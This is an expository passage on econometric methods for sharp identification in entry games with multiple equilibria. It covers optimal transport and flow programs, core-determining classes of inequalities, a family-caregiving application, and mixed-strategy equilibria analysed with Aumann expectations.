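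For any cut that leaves the unlimited pipes intact, let V be the collection of equilibrium sets whose pipes from the source are also intact, and let Q(V) be their total probability. Let Z be the outcomes that belong to at least one member of V, and let A be the remaining outcomes. Water still reaches every outcome in Z, so the cut must sever all the pipes from Z to the sink. Its width is therefore at least 1 − Q(V) + P(Z). No equilibrium set in V contains a member of A, so the capacity L_θ(A) is at most 1 − Q(V). The inequalities give P(A) ≤ L_θ(A), so P(A) ≤ 1 − Q(V). The cut's width is therefore at least P(A) + P(Z), which is 1. So a flow of 1 exists, and with it a selection rule that reproduces the data.

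In the entry game with the earlier data, the candidate θ_1 = θ_2 = −0.8 violates one of the inequalities, although the bounds of Andrews and colleagues did not exclude it. The equilibrium set that contains only (1,1) must send 0.045 to that outcome, which can receive only 0.025. All the remaining probability can be assigned, so the largest flow is 0.980 instead of the required 1. The violated inequality is the one for the other three outcomes, which have a combined share of 0.975 but a capacity of only 0.955.

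The shortfall in the flow and the gap in the inequality are both 0.020 because of the duality theory of transport problems, which goes back to Leonid Kantorovich. Suppose shipping costs 1 per unit along a forbidden route and nothing along a permitted one. Ekeland and colleagues use duality to show that the minimum shipping cost equals the largest violation, P(A) − L_θ(A), over all sets A. At least 2 per cent of markets would therefore have to be out of equilibrium for θ_1 = θ_2 = −0.8 to fit the data.

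Zvi Artstein proved the general result in 1983, before it was used in economics, with an extension of the marriage theorem. He showed that a probability distribution can belong to a random point that always lies inside a given random set exactly when it gives each compact set A no more than the probability that the random set meets A. This condition is now known as Artstein's inequality. In a game, the random set is the set of equilibria and the random point is the outcome that the players reach. Galichon and Henry also prove their theorem for infinitely many outcomes, by a different route that relies on a theorem of Volker Strassen, but the list of inequalities is then infinite too.

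### Checking a parameter value

A game with n outcomes has 2ⁿ − 2 inequalities at each x, one for every subset of outcomes except the empty set and the full set. A game with nine outcomes has 510, and Ciliberto and Tamer's six-airline game, with 64 outcomes, has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Even a small game can produce many inequalities. In an example by Henry and colleagues, two partners each invest strongly, weakly or not at all, and a single unknown number c scales both the costs and the benefits. Only seven of the nine combinations can be equilibria, but these give 127 inequalities, counting the trivial one for the full set. The true c is 1/4, each partner's shock is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, and every equilibrium is equally likely to be selected. The sharp identified set is the interval from 0.211 to 0.333. Both ends are determined by how often one partner invests weakly and the other not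 at all, which happens in one sixth of cases. If c were below 0.211, these outcomes would be the only equilibria in more than one sixth of cases, and if c were above 0.333, they would be equilibria in less than one sixth. The other inequalities don't narrow the interval, but they have to be checked to establish this.

Galichon and Henry describe two ways to avoid listing the inequalities. One uses the submodularity of the capacity, which means that L(A ∪ B) + L(A ∩ B) ≤ L(A) + L(B) for any two sets of outcomes A and B. An outcome therefore adds no more to the capacity of a large set than to that of a smaller set inside it, because it adds only the probability of the shock values at which it is an equilibrium and nothing already in the set is. In the entry game at θ_1 = θ_2 = −1, for example, (0,1) has a capacity of 0.421 on its own, but adding it to (1,0) raises the capacity by only 0.304.

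The difference L_θ(A) − P(A) is also submodular, since P is additive. Minimising a submodular function over sets is similar to minimising a convex function over numbers, and efficient algorithms for it exist. To check θ, one computes the capacity function at θ, either from formulas or by drawing many shocks and finding the equilibria at each, and then minimises L_θ(A) − P(A) over all sets A. The minimum is never positive, because the empty set gives zero, and θ is in the identified set if and only if the minimum is zero. The algorithm can stop as soon as it finds a negative value, because one violated inequality is enough to reject θ.

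The other way is to solve the transport problem itself. The researcher computes the probability q_u of each equilibrium set, marks the permitted routes, and asks a standard program for the largest flow. If it is 1, θ stays; if it is smaller, θ goes. Alternatively, one can give forbidden routes a cost of 1 and look for a plan that costs nothing. Galichon and Henry (2026), in *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*, set out a network simplex algorithm for problems of this kind:

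1. Build a first plan by shipping as much as possible from the first source to the first destination, then moving on to the next source or destination whenever one is used up.
2. Give every source and destination a price, so that on each route in use the two prices add up to the cost of the route.
3. If no unused route has prices that add up to more than its cost, the plan is optimal. Otherwise open such a route, which creates a loop, and shift as much as possible around the loop until some other route in it is empty. Then return to step 2.

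Galichon and Henry compared submodular minimisation with the flow program on an entry game with nine outcomes and 14 equilibrium sets. On a laptop of around 2009, submodular minimisation tested about 1,000 parameter values a second, and the flow program tested 100,000 in less than a second. They recommend the flow program for pure strategies. It does not apply when players may also randomise, but submodular minimisation still works for many such games. Using a core-determining class, a smaller list of inequalities that implies all the others, reduces computation further.

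These times cover only the check. In the test game, formulas give the probabilities of the equilibrium sets, but in most games the researcher has to simulate them by finding every equilibrium at many draws of the shocks, for each candidate θ. Henry and colleagues note that this step is unavoidable for anyone who wants the sharp set. They also estimate that a reasonably fine grid over five parameters has tens of billions of candidates. At 100,000 candidates a second, even ten billion would take 28 hours for a single value of x.

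### Who looks after an elderly parent

Galichon and Henry apply their method to families' decisions about care for an elderly parent, using 948 American families with two children from the National Long Term Care Survey. In 1984 the survey asked the parents which children helped them and for how many hours. The child who gave the most hours counts as the primary caregiver. If no child helped, or if the parent was in a nursing home, the parent counts as living alone. Seventy per cent of the parents fell into this group, although 85 per cent had problems with everyday activities, which the study treats as disability.

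The game comes from a 2002 article by Maxim Engers and Steven Stern. Each child decides whether to take part in the family's decision, and only a child who takes part can become the caregiver. Those who take part choose the arrangement that is best for them jointly and divide the gain equally through payments. A child who stays out still benefits if the sibling becomes the caregiver. Each child who takes part also receives a random payoff shock, which is normally distributed with mean −3 and variance 1 and so is usually negative.

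The game resembles the entry game because each child would prefer the other to take part. Suppose a disabled parent has two sons who both live nearby, and care by a son is worth 3 to each of them, a value the estimates allow. If his brother stays out, a son takes part if his shock is above −3. If his brother takes part, he joins only if his shock is above 0. When both shocks lie between −3 and 0, either brother taking part alone is an equilibrium. If the shocks are independent, this happens in about a quarter of such families.

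The researcher sees only the care arrangement, not who took part in the decision. With three possible arrangements, there are six inequalities for each combination of family characteristics. The study also allows the children to randomise, which changes the calculation of the capacity but not the form of the inequalities. The table gives the range of each parameter in the 95 per cent confidence region, in units of the standard deviation of the payoff shock.

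| Parameter | Range | Range if the first parameter is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a child's care when the parent is not disabled | −4.3 to 1.4 | 0 |
| Additional value when the parent is disabled | 2.0 to 7.3 | 2.7 to 4.1 |
| Effect of the caregiver living more than an hour away | −3.0 to −1.3 | −2.9 to −1.4 |
| Effect of the caregiver being a first-born daughter, compared with a first-born son | 0.4 to 2.4 | 0.5 to 2.3 |

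Families value a child's care more when the parent is disabled, less when the child lives far away, and more when it comes from a first-born daughter than from a first-born son. The data do not show whether they value it at all when the parent is not disabled. Engers and Stern had already found the effect of first-born daughters, but they used an assumption to rule out multiple equilibria. The study's main aim was to learn whether the finding depends on that assumption, and it does not. The confidence region also excludes some combinations of values that the separate ranges allow, such as very large effects of both distance and a first-born daughter.

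Two choices by Galichon and Henry call for some caution. They fix the distribution of the shocks instead of estimating it, and they mention an exponential distribution as an alternative but report no results for it. They construct the region by starting from one point inside it, such as Engers and Stern's estimates, and searching outwards in many directions. This takes a few hours on a laptop, but it assumes the region is connected, so the search could miss a separate piece.

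### Starting from the unobservables

In their 2017 work on models with instrumental variables, Andrew Chesher and Adam Rosen derive sharp sets by asking which shocks are possible given the outcome, rather than which outcomes are possible given the shocks. Henry (2022), in *Optimal transport theory in incomplete econometric models*, points out that the restriction a model places on outcomes and shocks can be written either way.

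In the entry game, a market with outcome (1,0) must have ε_1 above 0 and ε_2 below −θ_2, and each other outcome has its own region of shock values. Chesher and Rosen's condition is that, for every set S of shock values, the share of markets whose region lies entirely inside S cannot exceed the probability that the shocks fall in S. If S is the region for (1,0), this gives P(1,0) ≤ (1 − Φ(θ_2))/2, the same bound as before, and if S is the union of the regions for (1,0) and (0,1), it gives the inequality for the pair. In general, the union of the regions for the outcomes in a set A contains exactly the shock values at which some member of A is an equilibrium, so its probability is the capacity of A. The two approaches therefore give the same set when the researcher has a model of the whole game and knows the distribution of the shocks, and in that case there is little reason to prefer one.

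The approach of Chesher and Rosen is more useful when part of the model is missing. Suppose the researcher is willing to assume that firm 2 responds optimally to firm 1 and that ε_2 is standard normal, but nothing about how firm 1 behaves or how the firms' shocks are related. Firm 1's entry is then an endogenous explanatory variable: it affects firm 2's profit and may be correlated with ε_2, and no equation explains it. Each outcome still restricts ε_2. If firm 2 stays out, ε_2 must be below 0 if firm 1 is absent and below −θ_2 if firm 1 is present. If firm 2 enters, ε_2 must be above the same limits. The inequalities that matter for θ_2 are

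P(0,0) + P(1,0) ≤ 1 − Φ(θ_2) and P(1,1) ≤ Φ(θ_2).

With the shares from the worked example, they place θ_2 between −1.96 and −0.29. The full game gave −1.33 to −0.60, so the assumptions about firm 1 cut the interval's width by more than half. A researcher who doubts those assumptions can report the wider interval, which still rules out a zero effect of competition on firm 2.

An instrument can narrow the interval. Suppose a variable such as firm 1's distance from its hub affects whether firm 1 enters but has no direct effect on firm 2's profit and is independent of ε_2. The two inequalities must then hold at every value of the variable. If firm 1 almost always enters at some value, P(0,0) and P(0,1) are close to zero there, and the two inequalities together nearly determine Φ(θ_2). This is Tamer's argument from extreme characteristics, but the inequalities also use less extreme values.

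The same approach can be used without assuming that the researcher knows the distribution of the shocks. If the shocks are independent of the instrument, the probability that they fall in S is unknown but the same at every value of the instrument. It must therefore be at least as large as the share of markets with regions inside S at each of those values. A parameter value is not ruled out if a single distribution of the shocks satisfies all these conditions. Ekeland and colleagues instead fix only some averages of the shocks, for example by assuming that their mean is zero. This is no longer a standard transport problem, but they show that it has a similar dual form.

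## Four firms of two types: which inequalities are needed

The two-firm game needs only five inequalities, and the Ciliberto-Tamer bounds imply all of them. With more firms, the number of inequalities grows quickly, and bounds on single outcomes are usually not enough. Beresteanu and colleagues illustrate both points with a four-firm game, which is small enough to work through in full.

### The game

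Two of the firms are of type 1 (large chains, for example) and two are of type 2 (small chains). Firms of the same type have the same payoffs and the same payoff shock, and the researcher sees only how many firms of each type enter. An outcome (y_1, y_2) gives the numbers of type 1 and type 2 entrants. Each number is 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine outcomes and 2⁹ = 512 sets of outcomes, with one inequality for each set.

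An entrant of type 1 earns θ_11(y_1 + y_2) − ε_1, and an entrant of type 2 earns θ_21y_1 + θ_22y_2 − ε_2, where y_1 and y_2 are the numbers of entrants of each type, including the firm itself. All three θ's are negative, and θ_21 is below θ_22, so a type 2 firm loses more from a type 1 rival than from another type 2 firm. The shocks are costs here, so a low value encourages entry. They are independent and standard normal.

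Beresteanu and colleagues set (θ_11, θ_21, θ_22) to (−0.15, −0.20, −0.10). With ε_1 = −0.20 and ε_2 = −0.25, a single type 1 firm earns 0.05. A second type 1 firm would lose 0.10 by entering, and a type 2 firm would lose 0.05, so (1,0) is an equilibrium. (0,2) is also an equilibrium, because the two type 2 firms earn 0.05 each and a type 1 firm would lose 0.25 by entering. The number of entrants differs between these equilibria, so the model no longer gives an ordinary likelihood for that number.

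The outcomes (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0) are all equilibria at other shock values. The game has 14 different equilibrium sets. For each outcome, the table shows the percentage of markets in which it is the only equilibrium, the percentage in which it occurs in the simulated data, and the percentage in which it is an equilibrium at all, which is its capacity.

| Outcome | Only equilibrium | Observed | Capacity |
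|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 30.21 | 30.21 | 30.21 |
| (0,1) | 2.21 | 2.31 | 2.44 |
| (1,0) | 3.15 | 3.35 | 3.60 |
| (0,2) | 27.49 | 27.79 | 28.34 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| (2,0) | 25.61 | 26.01 | 26.42 |
| (1,2) | 1.43 | 1.58 | 1.80 |
| (2,1) | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| (2,2) | 7.52 | 7.52 | 7.52 |

Readers reproducing these numbers from the supplement will find that its payoff formulas count only a firm's rivals, although its results fit the version above. Its list of observed shares also swaps (0,1) with (1,0) and (1,2) with (2,1).

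### Redundant inequalities

Most of the 512 inequalities are redundant for the same reason as in the two-firm game. If two separate groups of outcomes never contain equilibria at the same payoff shocks, the inequality for the combined group is the sum of the inequalities for the two groups. In this game, for example, (0,1) and (2,0) are never equilibria together, so the inequality for the pair follows from the inequalities for each outcome alone.

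The inequality for a larger set of outcomes is therefore needed only if shared equilibria link all the outcomes in the set. The set containing (0,1), (1,0) and (0,2) meets this condition, because (1,0) is sometimes an equilibrium together with (0,1) and sometimes together with (0,2).

Beresteanu and colleagues report that this reasoning leaves 26 inequalities, which they do not list, compared with 9 for the method of Andrews, Berry and Jia and 18 for that of Ciliberto and Tamer. The linking test alone leaves 39 sets, and further eliminations reduce these to 14, so the number of inequalities depends on how far one takes the elimination. In any case, checking the sharp set takes little more work than checking the outer sets.

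Their Theorem D.3 makes the argument easier to apply. Suppose we divide the possible payoff shocks into regions and, for each region, collect every outcome that is an equilibrium somewhere in it. If no outcome belongs to two collections, we only need to check the inequalities for sets of outcomes that lie inside a single collection.

In a four-firm entry game of the Bresnahan-Reiss kind, if the researcher sees which firms enter, there are 16 outcomes and 65,536 sets of outcomes. If all equilibria at given shocks have the same number of entrants, the outcomes can be grouped by that number, and only the inequalities for subsets within each group are needed. The groups with zero, one, two, three and four entrants contain 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 outcomes. They have 2 + 16 + 64 + 16 + 2 = 100 subsets, counting the empty set each time, so at most 100 inequalities remain.

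The outcomes of the two-type game divide less neatly because its equilibria can differ in the number of entrants. Only (0,0) and (2,2) are separate from the other seven outcomes, which form one collection.

### How much the extra inequalities narrow the set

When (0,0) or (2,2) is an equilibrium, it is the only one, so their shares give two equations:

P(0,0) = Φ(−θ_11)Φ(−θ_22)

P(2,2) = Φ(4θ_11)Φ(2θ_21 + 2θ_22)

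Given θ_11, the first equation determines θ_22 and the second determines θ_21. The values that satisfy both equations form a curve in three dimensions, which is almost straight over the short stretch that fits the data. All the identified sets are segments of this curve and differ only in where they end. For this comparison, Beresteanu and colleagues add the two equations to the upper bounds of Andrews, Berry and Jia, because the upper bounds alone would give a larger set.

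| Parameter | True value | Andrews, Berry and Jia | Ciliberto and Tamer | Sharp set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ_11 | −0.15 | −0.154 to −0.144 | −0.153 to −0.146 | −0.152 to −0.147 |
| θ_21 | −0.20 | −0.206 to −0.195 | −0.204 to −0.197 | −0.203 to −0.198 |
| θ_22 | −0.10 | −0.106 to −0.096 | −0.104 to −0.097 | −0.103 to −0.098 |

The Ciliberto and Tamer intervals are 27 per cent narrower than those of Andrews, Berry and Jia, and the sharp intervals are 54 per cent narrower. The sharp segment runs from about (−0.152, −0.198, −0.098) to about (−0.147, −0.203, −0.103), so along it a stronger effect of competition on type 1 firms goes with weaker effects on type 2 firms.

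The ends of the segments show where the extra precision comes from. As θ_11 becomes more negative along the curve, (0,2) is an equilibrium more often and (2,0) less often. The three methods stop this movement at different points:

- The upper bounds of Andrews, Berry and Jia stop it at −0.154, where the capacity of (2,0) has fallen to its observed share of 26.01 per cent.
- The Ciliberto-Tamer bounds stop it at −0.153, where (0,2) is the only equilibrium in 27.79 per cent of markets, again its observed share.
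- The sharp set ends at −0.152, where all the equilibria belong to the group (0,1), (1,0) and (0,2) in 33.45 per cent of markets, which is how often the group occurs.

The bound on the group is tighter because it includes markets in which two members of the group are equilibria. The lower bounds on single outcomes leave these markets out because neither outcome is the only equilibrium, even though the firms must play one of the two. The bound on the group (2,0), (1,2) and (2,1) is tighter at the other end of the segment for the same reason.

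All the intervals are short because the game has several equilibria in only 1.4 per cent of markets, so the selection rule affects few outcomes. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much a researcher would gain in practice. A difference of a few thousandths would matter little in an application, but stronger competition would enlarge the multiplicity region and widen the gap between the methods.

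Beresteanu and colleagues also recomputed the sharp set with a general optimisation routine that ignores the structure of the game, and got the same result. Checking a million candidate values took less than a minute, so for a game of this size, finding the redundant inequalities is convenient but not necessary.

### When single-outcome bounds must miss something

A made-up game with three outcomes, A, B and C, shows the problem. In 10 per cent of markets only A is an equilibrium, in 10 per cent only B, in 30 per cent both A and B, and in 50 per cent only C. The capacities are therefore 40 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and 50 per cent for C. Suppose that A and B each occur in 40 per cent of markets and C in 20 per cent. Every outcome is within its capacity, but no selection rule can produce these data, because A or B occurs in 80 per cent of markets and at least one of them is an equilibrium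 in only 50 per cent.

The Ciliberto-Tamer bounds detect the contradiction, because C is the only equilibrium in half of all markets and so must occur at least that often. With three outcomes, these bounds detect every such contradiction, since the inequality for a pair is equivalent to a lower bound on the remaining outcome. If a fourth outcome, D, is an equilibrium whenever C is, neither C nor D is ever the only equilibrium, so the lower bound on each is zero. If A and B still occur in 40 per cent of markets each, and C and D in 10 per cent each, the data satisfy every upper and lower bound on single outcomes but still violate the inequality for the pair A and B.

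Theorem D.5 gives general conditions for such failures. It applies at a θ where the game always has an equilibrium, two particular outcomes, t_1 and t_2, are sometimes both equilibria, and for every pair of outcomes there are payoff shocks at which neither is an equilibrium. Some distribution of outcomes then satisfies all the upper bounds of Andrews, Berry and Jia, although no selection rule can produce it.

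The condition for the Ciliberto-Tamer bounds is stricter. The probability that the game has several equilibria must exceed the probability that t_1 is one of several equilibria plus the probability that t_2 is. Suppose t_1 and t_2 each occur as often as their capacities allow. Their total probability then exceeds the capacity of the pair, because it counts twice the markets in which both are equilibria. The other outcomes must then occur less often, and the condition ensures that they can without falling below their lower bounds.

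In the two-firm entry game, (1,0) and (0,1) are the only outcomes that can be equilibria together, so both are equilibria whenever the game has several. The probabilities that each is one of several equilibria therefore add up to twice the probability that the game has several equilibria, and the condition fails. This agrees with the earlier finding that the Ciliberto-Tamer bounds are sharp in this game. In the four-firm game, (0,1) is one of several equilibria in 0.23 per cent of markets and (1,0) in 0.46 per cent. These add up to 0.69 per cent, which is below the 1.4 per cent of markets with several equilibria, so the condition holds.

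The theorem guarantees only that such distributions exist. In an application, the simpler bounds give a wider set if and only if the observed shares are among these distributions at some θ outside the sharp set.

### Core-determining classes

A core-determining class is any list of outcome sets whose inequalities imply all the others. Galichon and Henry introduced the term and found a type of game that has a small one. In these games, the outcomes can be ordered so that every equilibrium set is a run of consecutive outcomes, and the payoff shocks can be ranked so that neither end of the run moves backwards as the rank rises. With n outcomes, it is then enough to check the sets consisting of the first k or the last k outcomes, for each k from 1 to n − 1. This gives 2n − 2 inequalities instead of 2ⁿ − 2.

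The inequalities for initial and final groups of outcomes are enough because one can pair markets with outcomes in order, starting with the lowest-ranked markets and the first outcomes on the line. If this pairing gives a market an outcome beyond the end of its stretch, then that outcome and the later ones together occur in a larger share of markets than the share in which at least one of them can be an equilibrium, so the inequality for that final group fails. If it gives a market an outcome before the start of its stretch, the inequality for an initial group fails in the same way.

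The two-type game almost has this structure. Galichon and Henry order the outcomes by the total number of entrants and then by the number of type 1 firms, which puts (1,1) between (0,2) and (2,0). At some shocks (0,2) and (2,0) are equilibria but (1,1) is not, so the equilibria are not consecutive in this order. But (1,1) belongs to only one equilibrium set, the one containing all three outcomes. So they check that its share does not exceed the probability of that set, subtract its share from that probability, and drop the outcome. The other eight outcomes satisfy the condition and need 14 inequalities, and the check on (1,1) brings the total to 15.

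Later work looks for the smallest class in any game, with or without such an order. Luo and Wang (2016), in *Core Determining Class*, find the redundant inequalities by drawing a network that links each equilibrium set to its members. They group equilibrium sets rather than outcomes, and require that the total probability of the sets in a group not exceed the combined share of all the outcomes those sets contain. A two-firm entry game has five equilibrium sets and so 30 inequalities of this form, but only five are needed.

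*Selecting Inequalities for Sharp Identification in Models with Set-Valued Predictions* (Luo, Ponomarev and Wang, 2025) gives a fuller characterisation, which adds to the linking test a second test on the outcomes outside a set. The upper bound on a set is equivalent to a lower bound on the outcomes outside it: the probability that one of them occurs must be at least the probability that all the equilibria lie among them. If these outcomes split into separate parts, and every equilibrium set contained in them lies within a single part, then the lower bounds on the parts imply the lower bound on the whole, and the upper bound on the original set is redundant.

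The bound on (0,2) alone is redundant because the lower bounds on four groups of other outcomes imply it. Every equilibrium set that excludes (0,2) lies inside one of these groups: (0,0) alone, (2,2) alone, the pair (0,1) and (1,0), and the trio (2,0), (1,2) and (2,1). Together, the lower bounds on how often these groups occur leave at most 28.34 per cent of markets for (0,2), which is exactly its capacity.

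Luo and colleagues prove that an inequality is needed if it passes both tests, except that the totals for separate collections of outcomes, such as (0,0) and (2,2) here, need separate treatment. They count 14 inequalities for the two-type game. In the table, a dash marks a bound that the others imply, and the figures are again percentages of markets at the true θ.

| Outcomes | At least | Observed | At most |
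|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 30.21 | 30.21 | 30.21 |
| (2,2) | 7.52 | 7.52 | 7.52 |
| (0,1) | 2.21 | 2.31 | 2.44 |
| (0,1), (1,0) | 5.58 | 5.66 | 5.81 |
| (0,1), (1,0), (0,2) | 33.30 | 33.45 | – |
| (1,1) | – | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| (2,0), (1,2), (2,1) | 28.34 | 28.63 | – |
| (1,2), (2,1) | 2.55 | 2.62 | 2.74 |
| (2,1) | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

The first two rows are equations. Together they take three inequalities to express, which are upper bounds on the probability of each row's outcome and on the combined probability of the other seven outcomes. The remaining rows contain 11 inequalities. The Ciliberto-Tamer bounds omit six of these, which are in the rows with two or three outcomes, and two of the six determine the ends of the sharp segment.

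The smallest class of inequalities depends on which equilibrium sets can occur but not on their probabilities. In the two-type game, the same 14 sets occur whenever the θ's are negative and θ_21 is below θ_22, so a researcher needs to find the class only once. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) relies on this result to use the same inequalities for every parameter value.

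Luo and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the list from small groups upwards, so the computation grows with the length of the list rather than with the number of possible sets. They apply it to entry games in which all firms differ and each firm's payoff depends on how many rivals enter.

| Firms | All inequalities | Needed if firms hurt each other | Needed if firms help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
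| 2 | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 254 | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 65,534 | 94 | 23,770 |
| 5 | about 10⁹ | 2,109 | not found within a minute |
| 6 | about 10¹⁹ | about 10⁶ | not found within a minute |

When firms hurt each other, the number of entrants is the same in every equilibrium, and Theorem D.3 alone removes nearly all the unnecessary inequalities. For four firms it leaves at most 100, and the smallest sufficient class has 94. (The figures in this column count each equation once, so two firms need four conditions rather than the earlier five.) When firms help each other, equilibria with different numbers of entrants overlap, and far fewer inequalities can be dropped with four firms.

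Even the smallest class is too large to use with six different firms, the number in Ciliberto and Tamer's airline study. Grouping firms into types greatly reduces the number of inequalities needed. A game with two types and six firms of each type needs only 344 of roughly 10¹⁴. But grouping requires assuming that firms of the same type are identical, including in their payoff shocks, which would be hard to defend for American and Delta.

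Some researchers shorten the list further by giving up exact sharpness. Luo and Wang's procedure for samples drops inequalities that the others nearly imply. In their simulation of firms' pricing decisions, the smallest class had 471 inequalities, and the procedure kept 185 on average in samples of 500 observations. The resulting set contained the true set in 97 of 100 samples. Koh also drops inequalities selectively, which loses some precision but speeds up computation.

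The alternative is Galichon and Henry's flow program, which requires no list but must be solved separately for every θ and every x. Luo and colleagues consider the list more useful when it is short and the observed characteristics that shift the outcomes take many values, because the researcher can then check each inequality at the value where it is tightest. When the list is very long and those characteristics take few values, the flow program may be the better choice.

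## Two firms that may randomise: the method of Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari

The inequalities so far assume that each firm either enters or stays out, without randomising, and that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists at every value of the payoff shocks. Molinari notes that one always exists in the two-firm game when neither firm gains from its rival's entry. When one firm gains and the other loses, some markets have no such equilibrium.

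### Markets without a pure-strategy equilibrium

Suppose firm 1 is a small shop that benefits from the customers a large store attracts, while firm 2, the store, loses sales to the shop. Let θ_1 = 1 and θ_2 = −1, and take a market with ε_1 = −0.5 and ε_2 = 0.5. The shop loses 0.5 on its own and earns 0.5 beside the store. The store earns 0.5 on its own and loses 0.5 beside the shop. If the market is empty, the store enters. The shop then enters too, which makes the store leave, and then the shop leaves as well. No pair of actions is an equilibrium. This happens whenever ε_1 lies between −1 and 0 and ε_2 between 0 and 1, which is the case in about 12 per cent of markets.

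Beresteanu and colleagues offer two repairs in their supplement, under the heading of Assumption D.1. One is to restrict the parameters to values at which a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists. In this game, with normally distributed shocks, that rules out every pair (θ_1, θ_2) with opposite signs before any data are used. This is a strong restriction, though it does not exclude the true value if firms play a pure-strategy equilibrium in every market.

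Alternatively, the researcher can allow all four outcomes at shock values without an equilibrium. This excludes no parameter value in advance, but it raises the capacity of every outcome by the probability of those shocks. Beresteanu and colleagues remark that this may be seen as the more conservative repair, but they recommend neither repair, and the sharp identified set can depend on the choice.

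A third option is to let the firms randomise. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability, and every game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A firm is willing to randomise only if entering and staying out earn it the same on average. In the example, the store and the shop each break even on entry if the other enters half the time, so in equilibrium each enters with probability 1/2.

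The table shows the percentage of markets in which each outcome can occur at θ_1 = 1 and θ_2 = −1, both when anything may happen and when mixed strategies are allowed.

| Outcome | Anything can happen | Mixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 25.0 to 36.7 | 28.4 |
| (1,0) | 42.1 to 53.7 | 45.0 |
| (0,1) | 7.9 to 19.6 | 10.8 |
| (1,1) | 13.3 to 25.0 | 15.8 |

If firms can use mixed strategies, the game here has exactly one equilibrium at every shock value, so the model has an ordinary likelihood. This requires assuming that when no pure-strategy equilibrium exists, the firms randomise with exactly the equilibrium probabilities.

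### From equilibria to outcome shares

When both θ's are negative, as in the rest of this section, a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists, and randomising adds a third equilibrium in the multiplicity region, alongside (1,0) and (0,1). In this third equilibrium, firm 1 enters with probability ε_2/(−θ_2), which makes firm 2 break even on entry, and firm 2 enters with probability ε_1/(−θ_1), which makes firm 1 break even. Each firm's probability of entry therefore depends on its rival's shock and not on its own. At θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 with both shocks equal to 0.5, each firm enters half the time, and all four outcomes have probability 1/4. Some of these markets end up empty although either firm could have made money there alone, and some end up with two firms that both lose money. Neither can happen in the multiplicity region under pure strategies.

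The researcher sees only what the firms did, not the probabilities they used. In Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011), in *Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions*, the route from the equilibria to the observed shares has four steps:

1. At each value of the shocks, list all the equilibria, pure and mixed. Because the list varies with the shocks, it is a random set.
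2. Turn each equilibrium into the four outcome probabilities that it implies. In the order (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), the equilibrium in which firm 1 enters alone becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). If the firms enter with probabilities σ_1 and σ_2, the equilibrium becomes ((1 − σ_1)(1 − σ_2), σ_1(1 − σ_2), (1 − σ_1)σ_2, σ_1σ_2). Write Q_θ for the resulting random set of probability vectors.
3. Pick one vector from Q_θ at every shock value and average over the distribution of the shocks. The average is the set of outcome shares under one selection rule.
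4. Collect the averages for all possible ways of picking. This collection is the Aumann expectation of Q_θ, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1965.

The Aumann expectation is the set of outcome shares that θ can produce, so θ is in the sharp identified set if and only if the observed shares belong to the Aumann expectation at every x. At θ_1 = θ_2 = −1, the expectation contains (0.250, 0.421, 0.304, 0.025), the shares if firm 1 wins every contested market, and (0.284, 0.333, 0.333, 0.050), the shares if the firms randomise in every contested market.

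This only restates the definition of the sharp set, but it is useful because the Aumann expectation is convex, meaning that if it contains two vectors of shares, it contains every vector on the line between them. Q_θ itself is not convex, since in the multiplicity region it consists of three separate points, but averaging over the shocks fills the gaps. To get halfway between the two vectors above, we can cut the multiplicity region into tiny tiles and let firm 1 win on half of each tile while the firms randomise on the other half. The shocks barely differ within a tile, so the average is almost exactly halfway. A theorem on integrals of random sets shows that the exact halfway point is also in the Aumann expectation. The argument needs shocks with a continuous distribution, because a single shock value with positive probability could not be split between the two outcomes.

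Under pure strategies, the Aumann expectation at θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 is a line segment, along which firm 1's share of the contested markets rises from zero to one. With mixed strategies, it is a solid body with a partly curved surface. The set may not be convex if a researcher restricts the selection rule, a case that Beresteanu and colleagues leave aside.

### Testing a parameter value

The support function of a closed convex set gives, for each direction u, the largest value of u·p among the points p of the set. A point q belongs to the set if and only if u·q does not exceed this value for any direction u.

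In a game, u assigns a number to each outcome. The product u·P is the average of that number across markets in the data, and the support function is the highest average that any selection rule could produce at θ. If u·P exceeds the support function for even one u, no selection rule reproduces the data at θ, and θ is outside the identified set.

Computing the highest achievable payment does not require the Aumann expectation, which would be hard to construct. The selection rule is free at every shock value, so the best rule simply picks the best-paid equilibrium in each market. Write h(Q_θ, u) for the payment from that equilibrium. The support function of the Aumann expectation is the average of h(Q_θ, u) over the shocks, and θ is in the sharp set if and only if

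max over u of { u·P(y | x) − E[h(Q_θ, u) | x] } = 0 for every x,

where u ranges over all vectors of length at most one. Longer vectors are unnecessary, because doubling every price doubles both terms. The maximum is never negative, because a price list of zeros gives zero. This is Theorem 3.2 of Beresteanu and colleagues. Their Theorem 2.1 gives the same condition for other models with several possible predictions, such as a linear prediction from data in which the researcher knows only the interval that each person's income falls into.

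For an example, take the candidate θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 and suppose that the observed shares are (0.280, 0.347, 0.347, 0.026). Let u = (1, 0, 0, −1), so that an empty market pays 1, a market with two firms costs 1, and a market with one firm pays nothing. The average payment in the data is 0.280 − 0.026 = 0.254. The highest payment that the model allows is the sum of these parts:

- Where (0,0) is the only equilibrium, which is a quarter of markets, the payment is 1. This adds 0.250.
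- Where (1,1) is the only equilibrium, the payment is −1. This subtracts 0.025.
- Where only one firm can enter in equilibrium, the payment is 0.
- In the multiplicity region, (1,0) and (0,1) pay 0, and the mixed equilibrium pays (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2) − ε_1ε_2 on average, which simplifies to 1 − ε_1 − ε_2. The best rule therefore selects the mixed equilibrium where the two shocks add up to less than 1, and a pure one elsewhere. This adds 0.024.

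The total is 0.249, which is less than 0.254, so the candidate is not in the sharp set.

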